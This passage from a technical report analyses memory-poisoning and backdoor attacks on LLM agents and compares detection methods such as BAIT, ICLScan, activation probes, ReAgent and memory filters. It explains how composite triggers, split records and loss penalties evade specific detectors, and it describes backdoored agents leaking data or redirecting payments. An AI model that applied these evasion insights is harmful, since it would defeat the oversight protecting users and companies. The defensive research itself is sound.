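| GPT-5.5 | 69.4 | 65.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 63.1 | 66.0 |

Four of the five products are within 5 percentage points of the measured rate. The product for GPT-5.4 is 16 points too high, mainly because the model stored 97 percent of the claims in the main test but only 81 percent in the end-to-end test.

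Multiplying the rates from separate tests can also give a wrong result because the tests use records that the assistant would not have stored. To prepare the use test, Pulipaka and colleagues asked each model directly to save each claim. When a model refused, they used the wording that another model had saved. Claude saved only 56.5 percent of the action claims on request, and for many of the others it was tested on a record it had declined to write. Its use rate of 60 percent therefore includes claims that might never have reached its memory.

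Testing the stages separately made sense because Claude stored so few action claims that a combined test would have left only about 15 cases for measuring retrieval and use. Separate rates show where an attack fails and give each stage a large enough sample. The measured end-to-end rate is a better estimate of overall risk, even with its wider margin of error.

That rate still depends on what the user asks next. If a share $c$ of later requests is close to the false claim, Kimi K2.6's end-to-end rate for action claims is

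$$0.66c + 0.03(1-c)$$

The result is 34.5 percent when half of the requests are close, as in the study's design, but about 6 percent when one in twenty is. An office assistant that pays Northgate every month is certain to receive a close request.

### Repeated attempts

A low success rate is less reassuring if the attacker can try again. With a success probability of $p$ per attempt, at least one of $m$ independent attempts succeeds with probability

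$$1-(1-p)^m$$

An attack that works 5 percent of the time succeeds at least once in 50 attempts with probability $1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$. The probability exceeds one half after 14 attempts.

The 92 percent figure assumes that the 50 attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. A 5 percent rate could also mean that 5 percent of assistants accept the attack every time and the others never do. Fifty attempts on one assistant would then have a 5 percent chance of success, the same as a single attempt. Sending the attack to 50 different companies would raise the chance of at least one success back to 92 percent if their assistants were vulnerable independently of one another, but they might not be, since many companies use the same few models.

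The end-to-end tests by Pulipaka and colleagues give some idea of whether attempts with different wordings succeed independently. With close requests, one wording got 81 percent of action claims into GPT-5.4's memory, and 85 percent got in with at least one of several wordings. A second wording that was equally effective and independent of the first would have raised the rate to 96 percent. For Kimi K2.6, extra wordings raised it only from 83 to 84 percent. Either the other wordings were much weaker, or some claims are hard to store however the attacker phrases them.

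Failed attempts can also warn the victim. When Claude didn't store an action claim with the memory tool, it openly refused in 61 percent of cases. If this happened independently each time, the chance that a user would see no warning in five failed attempts would be

$$0.39^5 \approx 0.009$$

or less than 1 percent. GPT-5.5 refused openly in only 2 percent of such cases, so an attacker could fail 50 times and still have about a 36 percent chance of causing no warning at all. These refusal rates combine results for the main attack and the older fake review, and a better-disguised text might produce fewer warnings.

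### The case for reporting the worst case

It makes sense for security researchers to publish the highest success rate they found. Attackers choose their methods, so a system is about as safe as its resistance to the best attack available. An average that includes weak attacks can hide a serious problem. GPT-5.5 stored behaviour claims in 28.5 percent of trials across three attacks and five defence settings, but in 99.8 percent of trials under the strongest attack with no defence.

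One careful demonstration with a 99.8 percent success rate is enough to establish that a weakness exists, but a low rate shows only that the attacks tried so far don't work well. A better attack may appear later.

The worst case is most relevant when the attacker can find it in advance, as a supply-chain attacker can. Huang and colleagues trained 15 backdoored models, using three LLaMA sizes and five poisoning ratios. The average ASR was 85 percent and the lowest was 28 percent. Only three models had an ASR of exactly 100 percent, but an attacker could run the same tests privately and publish one of those three, so 100 percent is a better estimate for this attacker than 85 percent.

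A content attacker often can't choose so freely, because they may not know which assistant will read the poisoned document or how its memory works. The average write rate was 70 percent across the six models, two kinds of claims and two memory setups in the main tests by Pulipaka and colleagues. This average weights every combination equally, which is unlikely to match what people use, but it is closer to what an attacker who is guessing would face. An attacker who knows that the victim uses ChatGPT should expect a rate nearer the top of the range.

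A worst-case rate is most useful when reported with the conditions that produced it and the results under other conditions. Pulipaka and colleagues do this in their end-to-end analysis, which gives separate results for close and distant requests, and for one fixed wording and the best of several.

### From a high rate to a real risk

Let $C$ mean that an attack's preconditions are in place, for example that a company has installed the backdoored model and that a request contains the trigger. Let $S$ mean that the attack succeeds. The probability of a successful attack is then

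$$\Pr(C \cap S) = \Pr(C)\,\Pr(S \mid C)$$

An ASR estimates $\Pr(S \mid C)$. When it is close to 1, the attack almost always succeeds once the preconditions hold, so the overall risk is nearly equal to $\Pr(C)$. Since the user can't rely on the model to notice the attack, protection has to make $C$ less likely, for instance by controlling who supplies the model, which tools can run code, who can write to a shared memory and whether text in a document can create a record.

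Earlier results suggest that this can work. Even with the same models, Collaborative Shadows almost never succeeded without the attacker's added subtask, and a few genuine records nearly stopped MINJA in a small test.

The experiments don't measure how often deployed agents are compromised, because the researchers set up the preconditions themselves. Microsoft's report of companies trying to influence assistants' memories shows only that some preconditions occur in practice.

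An attack with a lower success rate can do more damage if it reaches more companies. Suppose that one company in 1,000 installs a backdoored model that always works when triggered, and that the attacker can supply the trigger. The backdoor then succeeds at 0.1 percent of companies. An email attack that reaches one company in ten, with an end-to-end success rate of only 5 percent, succeeds at 0.5 percent. These figures are invented, but the email attack could easily succeed at more companies in practice too, because sending an email is much easier than getting a company to adopt a model.

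Successful attacks also differ in how much harm they do. Making a model label a sad message "joy" may do no damage, while one false record about Northgate's bank account could redirect every payment until someone notices.

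## Detecting a backdoored model

A defender can look for signs of a backdoor in the training data, the model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), the inputs, or mismatches between an agent's stated reasoning and its actions, but few defenders can check all of these.

| What to inspect | Company that trains the model | User who downloads it | Customer who uses it through an API |
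|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes | No | No |
| Weights and activations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stated reasoning and actions | Yes | Yes | If the provider shows them |

A user who downloads a finished model has its weights but not its training data. Some tests also need the clean model that the attacker started from, or examples containing the trigger, and this user may have neither. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) assumes a user who can only send text and read the replies. In practice, this describes many people who download models, even though they have the weights.

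### Three older tests of the input

The attacker controls training in the Composite Backdoor Attack, so Huang and colleagues tried only defences that work on a trained model. They chose three methods designed for older models and simpler triggers.

ONION looks for words that make a text improbable. It uses a small language model to compute the perplexity of the text $x$ with and without each word $w_i$:

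$$s_i = \text{PPL}(x) - \text{PPL}(x \text{ without } w_i)$$

If the score $s_i$ is above a threshold, ONION deletes the word before the text reaches the main model. It removed none of the instruction keys and 12.1 percent of the input keys. Huang and colleagues attribute this to their keys barely changing the perplexity, but their measurements showed a large rise for the instruction. The key was at the end of the sentence in those measurements and was the second word in the ONION test, which may explain the difference.

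IMBERT scores each word by the suspect model's own attention, a measure of how strongly the word influences the processing of the others, and masks or deletes the highest-scoring words. On the Emotion dataset, the attack success rate stayed above 95 percent afterward. Huang and colleagues suspect that attention is less informative in a model that generates text than in the classifiers IMBERT was made for.

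STRIP was the only one of the three methods tested on images. It blends the input image with each of 100 clean images, asks the model the same question about each blend, and counts how often the most common answer appears. A backdoored input should keep producing the attacker's answer, while a clean one should give varied answers. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of clean inputs, STRIP detected under 30 percent of the backdoored ones. Answers to clean inputs often stayed constant too, because they depended heavily on the question. Blending may also have obscured the red patch that served as the image key, which would have kept the backdoor from activating.

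Huang and colleagues did not run the same filters on a one-key version, so these tests don't show how much the second key helped. A single ordinary word can also get past ONION. In *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) used everyday triggers such as "update", and ONION rated an average of about 20 other words in the request as more suspicious than the trigger. It ranked "cf", a meaningless trigger from earlier work, as the most suspicious word every time.

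### What a second key does to the search

A second key is a disadvantage for the attacker against a filter that deletes words, because removing either key stops the backdoor. If a filter caught each key half the time, independently, only a quarter of prompts containing both keys would still activate the backdoor.

Splitting the trigger across components helps an attacker evade a test that examines one component at a time, because each component holds only one odd word. Running the model on one suspicious component with hundreds of ordinary requests would probably not expose the backdoor either.

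The second key also makes it much harder to search for an unknown trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and one token per key, the number of candidates is

$$50{,}000 \text{ for one key}, \qquad 50{,}000^2 = 2.5 \times 10^9 \text{ for two}$$

At 1,000 candidates per second, the first search takes 50 seconds and the second about 29 days. Three keys would take roughly 4,000 years.

If one key had some effect alone, a defender could search for the keys one at a time instead of testing every pair. Each key would take at most 50,000 tests to find, for a total of 100,000. The negative examples in composite training remove that partial effect, which makes the search up to 25,000 times longer. Where the training was too weak to remove it, as in LLaMA-30B at the lowest poisoning ratio, a defender could still search for one key at a time.

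Practical methods use gradients to search for triggers instead of trying every combination, but they work only if part of a trigger has some effect on its own. Longer triggers are harder for them to find, even when the words are together. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several of these methods on the one-token trigger "mb" and the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously". The older methods recovered "mb" in some configurations, and they fell furthest behind the paper's own method on the longer phrase. The tests don't cover keys in separate components.

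### Searching for the attacker's output instead

A defender usually doesn't know the attacker's chosen output either. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, notes that a seven-token output from a vocabulary of 32,000 has up to $32{,}000^7$ possibilities, or about $3 \times 10^{31}$. It presents a way to search for the output without knowing the trigger.

When a model is trained to produce the same sentence many times, each word in that sentence strongly predicts the next, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT appends the same vocabulary token to about 20 ordinary prompts, as if the model had begun its answer with it, and averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts. It then follows the few most likely continuations and drops those where the model is uncertain. If one sequence stays highly probable whatever the prompt, BAIT flags the model. It has to try every token in the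 vocabulary as a starting point, but the number of trigger keys does not affect the search.

BAIT is also one of the few methods that researchers have tested on composite backdoors. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes a test on standard backdoors and on composite ones, whose triggers combine a phrase in the system prompt with another in the user's input. BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random backdoored model gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average combines both kinds of backdoor and doesn't determine the false-alarm rate, which depends on the chosen threshold.

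BAIT is less suited to agents because it looks for a fixed target sentence, while a backdoored assistant that changes the payee would write a different payment order each time. Hasan and Hossain add that an attacker could evade BAIT by putting parts of the target sentence into harmless training answers.

ICLScan relies on a backdoored model learning a second backdoor more easily than a clean model does. The tester writes a prompt with many correct examples and a small share that pair a made-up trigger with a made-up response. The tester then queries the model with that trigger and flags the model if it gives the made-up response too often. In its developers' tests, ICLScan had nearly perfect precision and recall on word, phrase, sentence and composite triggers with 10 to 20 queries. However, the tester has to know what kind of output the attacker wants.

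### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that needs to know neither the trigger nor the output. It reduces the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, with 510 different text-generation settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned examples, including the trigger.
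2. It groups similar outputs and collects the fragments that recur.
3. It cuts these fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of ordinary prompts and gives it a score.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes the outputs enough.

The score in step 3 is a loss averaged over a set of prompts $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

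The attention term is low if tokens in the rest of the prompt attend only weakly to candidate $x$, a pattern Bullwinkel and colleagues found to be typical of triggers. The entropy term is low if the output becomes predictable, and the divergence term is low if the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ balance the three terms.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 whose backdoor produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate is 21 percent. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested BAIT and ICLScan on some of their fixed-sentence models. The table gives detection rates in percent.

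| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67 | 83 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43 | 0 | 67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92 | 33 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77 | 42 | 83 |

BAIT's figures match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models. They can't be shares of 6 or 12, so they may include one additional model per family. Even so, both methods did worse than their developers had reported, and ICLScan detected nothing until the testers gave it the attacker's output.

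All the triggers in this study were single fixed phrases, and many worked even when incomplete. In the smallest model, one token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses. Composite training already does this. The scanner also tests unbroken strings at the start of a prompt, so even if both keys of a composite trigger leaked, it would probably never put each in its own component. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence and says it works best on backdoors with a fixed output.

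Hasan and Hossain feed each of a model's replies back to it as the next input, which makes its output drift towards its training data. They ran chains of up to ten steps from 20 everyday prompts on six backdoored models. Five of the models produced malicious text at least once, but only 19.2 percent of the 120 combinations of prompt and model led to a detection, with two false alarms. Stopping after four steps still detected the same five models and removed the false alarms. Each of these backdoors needed only a specific word, and a chain is much less likely to trigger a composite backdoor, because it would have to produce two keys in the right places by chance.

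It is also possible to look for the trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the weights of the trusted base model and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token $v$ in the early layers. Because ordinary fine-tuning also amplifies some tokens, he compares this value, $s_v$, with its mean $\mu_v$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$ across several clean fine-tuned models:

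$$z_v = \frac{s_v - \mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

After discarding punctuation and short fragments, the method returns the token with the highest score. That token was part of the real trigger for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, and a related detection test flagged none of six clean models. But when the attacker added the score to the training loss as a penalty, the method failed on all eight models, and the backdoor still worked every time. The triggers were short phrases in one place. Because the method scores tokens separately, it wouldn't need to search pairs of tokens if a trigger were split into two keys, but Khilar did not test whether a split trigger leaves a strong enough trace to detect.

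Triggers based on meaning are harder to identify. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer the trigger condition, such as "the year is 2028", from a known malicious action, and succeeded only with toy backdoors. For a model with a backdoor triggered by a deployment marker, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranked phrases like "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them activated the backdoor. Such a result gives an investigator a topic to examine, but doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

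### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations while the model runs. It can raise an alarm when a trigger takes effect, even if the defender could not have found the trigger in advance.

*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) tests whether probes can detect triggers in a backdoored agent's context. Each probe is a logistic regression trained on the final token's activations in a late layer, using equal numbers of contexts with and without the trigger. Contexts with observation triggers, which appear in something the agent reads, were cut off at the trigger's last token, just before the agent would act. The probes were over 96 percent accurate on three models, both for these triggers and for triggers in the user's request.

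The probe is less useful than its accuracy suggests. It predicted better than chance which runs would contain the trigger before the trigger appeared, so some of its accuracy may come from other differences between the runs. Accuracy on an equal split also doesn't show how common false alarms would be in ordinary use. If the probe is wrong on 4 percent of harmless contexts and one context in 10,000 contains the trigger, there will be about 400 false alarms for each context that contains it.

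This kind of probe also needs examples with the trigger, which a user who downloads the model won't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier method that doesn't need them. It runs the model on generic pairs of contrasting texts, takes the difference between their activations as a direction, and measures how strongly later activations point in that direction. The ROC-AUC was above 99 percent on models that Anthropic had backdoored for research. The paper cautions that the signal may be absent in another model family or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

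*LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that separate activations into many distinct features. In models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, some features distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones almost perfectly, but suppressing those features didn't necessarily stop the backdoor.

None of these studies reports results for composite or ordered triggers. A probe that reads the model's state after the last key might still work, because the model must somehow represent that the full condition is met. But a probe trained on single triggers could also respond to one key alone, and only tests with partial triggers would reveal that.

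Results can also change sharply with the clean data used for comparison. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called Watch the Weights on agents that leaked user data to an attacker's server. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the agent's, finds the main directions of change and measures how strongly activations follow them on clean examples. It then flags any task whose activations fall outside the range seen on those examples. In its developers' tests, the method had detected 56 to 100 percent of backdoor prompts with at most 1 percent false alarms.

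The method detected every attack on the agents, but it also flagged 97 percent of harmless tasks on τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, and 100 percent on WebArena, a test of web agents, which is hardly better than flagging everything. On τ-Bench, ordinary airline requests looked abnormal because the researchers had calibrated the method mostly on general tool calls. The false alarm rate was higher on WebArena, even though they had calibrated it on 10,000 clean examples from the same environment. A company would probably have to calibrate the method on its own agent's normal work.

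### Comparing instructions, reasoning and actions

A defender can also ignore the trigger and check whether the agent is doing what the user asked. Li, Liang and colleagues do this with ReAgent, which makes two comparisons:

- **Reasoning and action.** At each step, the agent's own model judges whether the action matches the reasoning it has just written. An agent that plans to search a file and then deletes it fails this check.
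- **Instruction and plan.** When the task is over, the model reads only the agent's reasoning and reconstructs the instruction it seems to have been following. It then compares this with the user's real instruction.

An attacker who changes only the action risks failing the first check, while also changing the reasoning to justify the action risks failing the second. Li and colleagues tested both versions of the attack on three models. They use "ASR" for the share of malicious behaviour that escapes detection, labelled "missed attacks" in the table. Each cell gives the range across the models, in percent.

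| Task and backdoor | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system, reasoning and action | 24–30 | 4–5 |
| Operating system, action only | 24–47 | 3–6 |
| Database, reasoning and action | 4–10 | 6–8 |
| Database, action only | 2–33 | 5–10 |
| Shopping, reasoning and action | 12–37 | 16–24 |
| Shopping, action only | 10–48 | 12–22 |

On average, ReAgent missed 23 percent of attacks and raised a false alarm in 10 percent of harmless cases. Many false alarms came from small differences in wording, such as "below $40" in the request and "within my price range" in the reconstruction.

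The backdoor was hard to detect in shopping tasks because the agent bought Adidas whenever the user asked for sneakers, and Adidas shoes fit that request. The attack in Chain-of-Trigger, which makes the agent buy the most expensive item, could be hard to detect for the same reason. The second check may also come too late, because it runs only after the task, when the agent may already have deleted the data.

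Each backdoor in these tests had a one-word trigger. A check on behaviour should in principle work however many keys a trigger has, but it can't detect the backdoor until the full trigger occurs. ReAgent also relies on the suspect model to judge itself, and a supply-chain attacker could train that model to approve its own malicious actions. *PeerGuard* (2025) has a second agent check whether the first agent's reasoning supports its answer, which would avoid this problem if the two agents ran on different models.

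### Screening training data and live actions

Companies that train their own agents can check the data before training. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models, which classify text as safe or harmful, on two kinds of poisoned data. In direct poisoning, the attacker supplied examples in which a trigger led to a data leak. In environment poisoning, the attacker planted a prompt injection in pages or tools that a stronger agent used while producing training examples. Each table cell gives the percentage of poisoned examples detected, followed by the percentage of harmless examples flagged.

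| Guardrail | Direct, WebArena | Direct, τ-Bench | Environment, WebArena | Environment, τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0.0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the harmless τ-Bench examples because they contain addresses and card numbers, which are normal in customer-service records. Only AprielGuard had a good result, a 69.3 percent detection rate with no false alarms, but this was on data that contained an explicit prompt injection.

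Boisvert and colleagues argue that even this would not have stopped the attack, since more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples would remain and as few as 225 had some effect in the direct attack. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an ASR of 99.1 percent took 454 examples. Their case is stronger on τ-Bench, where 158 of 200 poisoned examples would get past the most sensitive guardrail and 100 had been enough for an ASR of 97 percent.

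Two guardrails that monitored the finished agents as they ran, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, did little better. On τ-Bench, the ASR stayed at 100 percent with either one. On WebArena, it was 92 percent without a guardrail, 85 percent with LlamaFirewall and 93 percent with Granite Guardian. Boisvert and colleagues attribute these results to the guardrails evaluating each input and output in isolation, even though the task can determine whether sending customer data to a server is legitimate or theft.

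Their triggers were also single strings. A composite backdoor would add many more altered examples to the training data, but most would be negative examples with correct answers, which contain no harmful action for a guardrail to detect.

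## Screening memory records for poison

A defender who can't keep hostile text away from an agent can still screen the memory records created from that text. A filter can run when the agent is about to store a record or when it retrieves one for a new request. Only a filter that runs at retrieval has access to that request. The main methods also differ in what they read and how they handle a suspicious record.

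| Method | Input | Decision | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation model | One record, sometimes with its source | Whether the text resembles an attack | Accept or reject |
| Novelty filter | One record and the existing memory | How unfamiliar the record is | Accept or reject |
| Consistency check | One record and the trusted records | Whether it contradicts them | Accept or reject |
| Risk score | One record, its source and the existing memory | How many warning signs it has | Store, or ask the user |
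| Trust score | One record, the agent's work on the task and the record's age | Whether the score exceeds a threshold | Accept or reject, then rank at retrieval |
| Sanitising rewrite | One or more records | Which parts look harmful | A cleaned text, or nothing |
| Comparison of reasoning | All the fetched records and the request | Which record leads to a different conclusion | The remaining records |

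### Filters that read one record at a time

Many moderation models look for injected commands. *When Agents Remember Too Much* tested two of them on its own GhostWriter messages. DataFilter, a model trained for this purpose, detected none. PromptArmor, which asks a general-purpose model to look for injected instructions, detected 85 percent of the messages that gave firm orders but only 6 percent of those that stated false facts or made polite requests.

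A novelty filter looks for unfamiliar content instead. The version in the *MemPoison* benchmark gives each record $x$ a score and rejects it above 0.68:

$$r(x) = 0.55\,n(x) + 0.25\,q(x) + 0.20\,e(x)$$

Here $n$ is the share of words that do not occur in trusted memory, $q$ measures new web domains and email addresses, and $e$ marks suspicious external references. A genuine first record about a new supplier scores high on this measure, while a false record about Northgate can score low because the memory already contains most of its words.

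The benchmark's consistency check compares a new record with a trusted record $m$ and rejects it if the highest score exceeds 0.58:

$$r(x,m) = \min\big(1,\; 0.45\,a(x,m) + 0.35\,s(x,m) + 0.20\,u(x)\big)$$

The three terms measure shared words, mismatched details such as email addresses, and words of change such as "update" or "replace". Suppose the office assistant has a trusted record of Northgate's email address, and a message announces a new one. With invented values of 0.6 for shared words and 1 for the other two terms, the score is

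$$0.45 \times 0.6 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.82$$

The filter rejects the message, but it would also reject a genuine change of address. If the memory has no trusted record about Northgate, the new record has nothing to contradict.

Sanitising methods try to save the useful part of a record. EraseAndCheck, originally a defence against harmful prompts, deletes suspicious passages and then checks whether the rest is safe and still worth storing. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* includes an auditor that works at retrieval instead. The auditor, either GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, returns a cleaned version of the fetched records before the agent reads them. Rewriting works best when a record combines a useful fact with a hidden command, and it can't salvage anything from a record whose only content is a false bank account number.

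### Twelve defences against the same attacks

The *MemPoison* benchmark also compares 12 defences. The table gives the ASR for single harmful records, attacks split over several records, and conditional records, which apply only in a particular situation. ASR is again the percentage of later answers that match the attacker's. The last column gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the memory contains no poison.

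| Defence | ASR, all | Single | Split | Conditional | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | – |
| Lower ranking for less trusted sources | 52.4 | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| Novelty filter | 43.4 | 41.1 | 20.4 | 54.1 | 0.4 |
| Consistency check | 20.1 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 0.7 |
| The three above combined | 10.7 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 0.6 |
| Language model as judge | 17.8 | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 0.6 |
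| PromptGuard, an injection detector | 27.7 | 12.6 | 30.4 | 35.1 | 1.1 |
| Input moderation | 30.8 | 14.7 | 31.6 | 39.6 | 0.8 |
| SmoothLLM, which judges altered copies | 28.1 | 9.2 | 31.4 | 37.6 | 1.2 |
| EraseAndCheck | 27.7 | 10.8 | 30.5 | 36.1 | 1.3 |
| Memory sanitisation | 27.3 | 8.4 | 29.8 | 37.0 | 1.4 |
| Perplexity filter | 58.6 | 50.5 | 45.2 | 68.8 | 33.1 |
| Perplexity plus novelty | 30.5 | 20.7 | 28.1 | 37.0 | 1.3 |

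The plain perplexity filter did worst. An agent's genuine records often contain hostnames, code and settings, to which a language model assigns low probability, while the poisoned records were mostly fluent prose.

The other defences seem to reduce accuracy very little, but readers can infer little about false alarms from the accuracy figures. The researchers set adjustable thresholds so that each filter would keep 85 percent of the harmless records in a separate sample, which means such a filter may reject about 15 percent of harmless records. The benchmark reports no measured false-alarm rate for any defence in the table.

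The accuracy test could hardly have shown a loss for the novelty filter, the consistency check or the combined defence, because the memory in that test contained only background records, which these filters admit without checking. An agent in daily use also has to learn new facts, and the test doesn't measure how many of those the filters would reject.

The researchers also designed a harder test, in which an essential fact was missing from the background and arrived later as a genuine update. They report results only for a control that rejects every update. The control had an ASR of 3.7 percent, lower than that of any defence in the table, but answered only 2.2 percent of the questions correctly. A low ASR is therefore poor evidence that a filter works unless the same test measures how much useful information the filter lets through.

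### The "structural blind spots"

The benchmark's researchers argue that filters that check records as they are written to memory have "structural blind spots". Such a filter decides before the later pieces of a split attack, or the request that activates a conditional record, have arrived.

To find out where attacks fail, the researchers followed the poisoned records through the system and averaged the results over the write-time defences. The filters blocked 40 percent of the single harmful records, while 26 percent reached the model and influenced its answer. Among conditional records, 47 percent reached the model and influenced its answer. In 39 percent of split attacks, the pieces got into memory but the agent didn't fetch them all. When the agent did fetch them all, they influenced the answer 84 percent of the time.

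This is good evidence that screening works less well against split attacks, but weaker evidence that it works less well against conditional records, whose higher ASR under a defence partly reflects a higher ASR without one. The language-model judge reduced the ASR by 73 percent for single records, 57 percent for split attacks and 75 percent for conditional records. A conditional record often states openly what the agent should do and when, such as sending a copy of each month-end report to an outside address, so a judge can recognise it as suspicious long before the condition is met.

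Ranking less trusted sources lower reduced the success rate of split attacks from 51.7 to 17.0 percent but barely affected the other two types of attack, possibly because a split attack can fail if one piece is missing.

### Risk scores and trust scores

A filter can combine several warning signs in one score. TechRadar describes a proposal from Forcepoint in which each record lists its source, the type of source, whether the user has confirmed it, and a risk score. Phrases meant to shape future behaviour, such as "from now on", raise the score, as does the sudden appearance of an unknown domain, contact or vendor. Records about payments, bank details, VPN settings or security contacts get extra weight whatever their source. If a new record contradicts an old one, the system holds it until the user confirms it.

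For the office assistant, this would refer a false notice about Northgate's bank account to the purchasing manager, who could phone Northgate. That is more useful than an automatic verdict, provided the manager does check. TechRadar gives no test results and cautions that scoring makes poisoning harder but does not change how an agent treats a false record that gets through.

Sunil and colleagues tested a scoring system on the health-records agent they had used to retest MINJA. An input check first looks for suspicious keywords and can call a language model for less obvious cases. A second check examines the agent's code and answer. The system then gives each record a trust score from 0 to 1, based on whether the code is safe and relevant, whether the answer is correct and whether the text contains known poisoning patterns. It stores only records that score high enough. The answer check would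 be hard to reproduce in a hospital because the test system used the dataset's own labels.

The researchers sent 101 attack requests to two versions of the agent. With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, 23 candidate records reached the scoring stage. None scored above 0.4, and the system rejected them all. The evaluation could identify only two of the 23 as coming from attack requests, so the memory stayed free of poison mainly because the system stored no records.

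With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect trust score of 1.0. Of those 82, 54 were poisoned. Judging by the totals, the 151 candidates were probably the 101 attack requests and 50 harmless ones. If so, the system accepted 53 percent of the poisoned records and 56 percent of the harmless ones, which is hardly better than chance. The 54 poisoned records contained a marker that the input check's keyword list should have caught.

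Sunil and colleagues conclude that such a system needs a carefully calibrated threshold, since it can be too strict or too loose. But both runs used the same default configuration, with different models. In the Gemini run, every rejected record scored 0.40 or less and every accepted one scored 1.0, so any threshold between those values would have given the same result. No threshold could have separated the 54 poisoned records from the 28 harmless ones, because they had the same score. The scores were wrong, apparently because the model treated the attackers' explanations as valid.

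The system also lowers each record's trust over time, on the assumption that old information is more likely to be outdated or corrupted. Neither run tested this properly, because the first stored no records and a simulated retrieval check in the second, with a threshold of 0.5, kept all 82.

Decay could even help an attacker. Suppose trust halves every 90 days. A genuine record of Northgate's bank account from a year ago, with an initial score of 1.0, would have fallen to

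$$2^{-365/90} \approx 0.06$$

A false record from last week with the same initial score would still score about 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant would ignore the genuine account number and use the false one. A stable fact doesn't become less true with age, so a system that uses decay needs some way to renew trust in such facts.

### AM-Sentry

AM-Sentry, the defence proposed in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, has a policy for saving records and a separate screen for retrieval. The saving policy comes in three versions. The simplest asks a language model whether a record is likely to be useful later. That version let through about 97 percent of GhostWriter messages with GPT-5.4-mini and 80 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

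In the second version, the model scores the record's origin $o$, trustworthiness $r$, type $t$ and usefulness $u$ from 0 to 1. A program then calculates a usefulness score $U$ and a vulnerability score $V$:

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t\,(1-o)$$

The policy saves a record if $U$ is above 0.4 and the vulnerability score $V$ is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1.0, and an email from an untrusted sender has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction emailed by an untrusted sender therefore has a $V$ of 0.8, and the policy rejects it.

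A fact, however, has a type score of 0, which makes $V$ zero whoever sent it. Contact information has a type score of 0.1, so a false email address from an untrusted sender has a $V$ of only 0.08. If the model rates the claim as essential, $U$ is at least 0.6 even with no trust, and the policy saves the record. This may help explain why the second version still admitted at least 70 percent of GhostWriter messages with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

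The third version uses a seven-item checklist, including whether the record could change the agent's behaviour, whether it contradicts other records and whether anyone could verify it. It immediately rejects any record that scores badly on the first item. A second model then checks for signs that a prompt injection has corrupted the first model's scores. This version admitted an average of 15 percent of the messages with the three larger models, but 77 percent with Llama 3.1 8B, which had trouble following the format.

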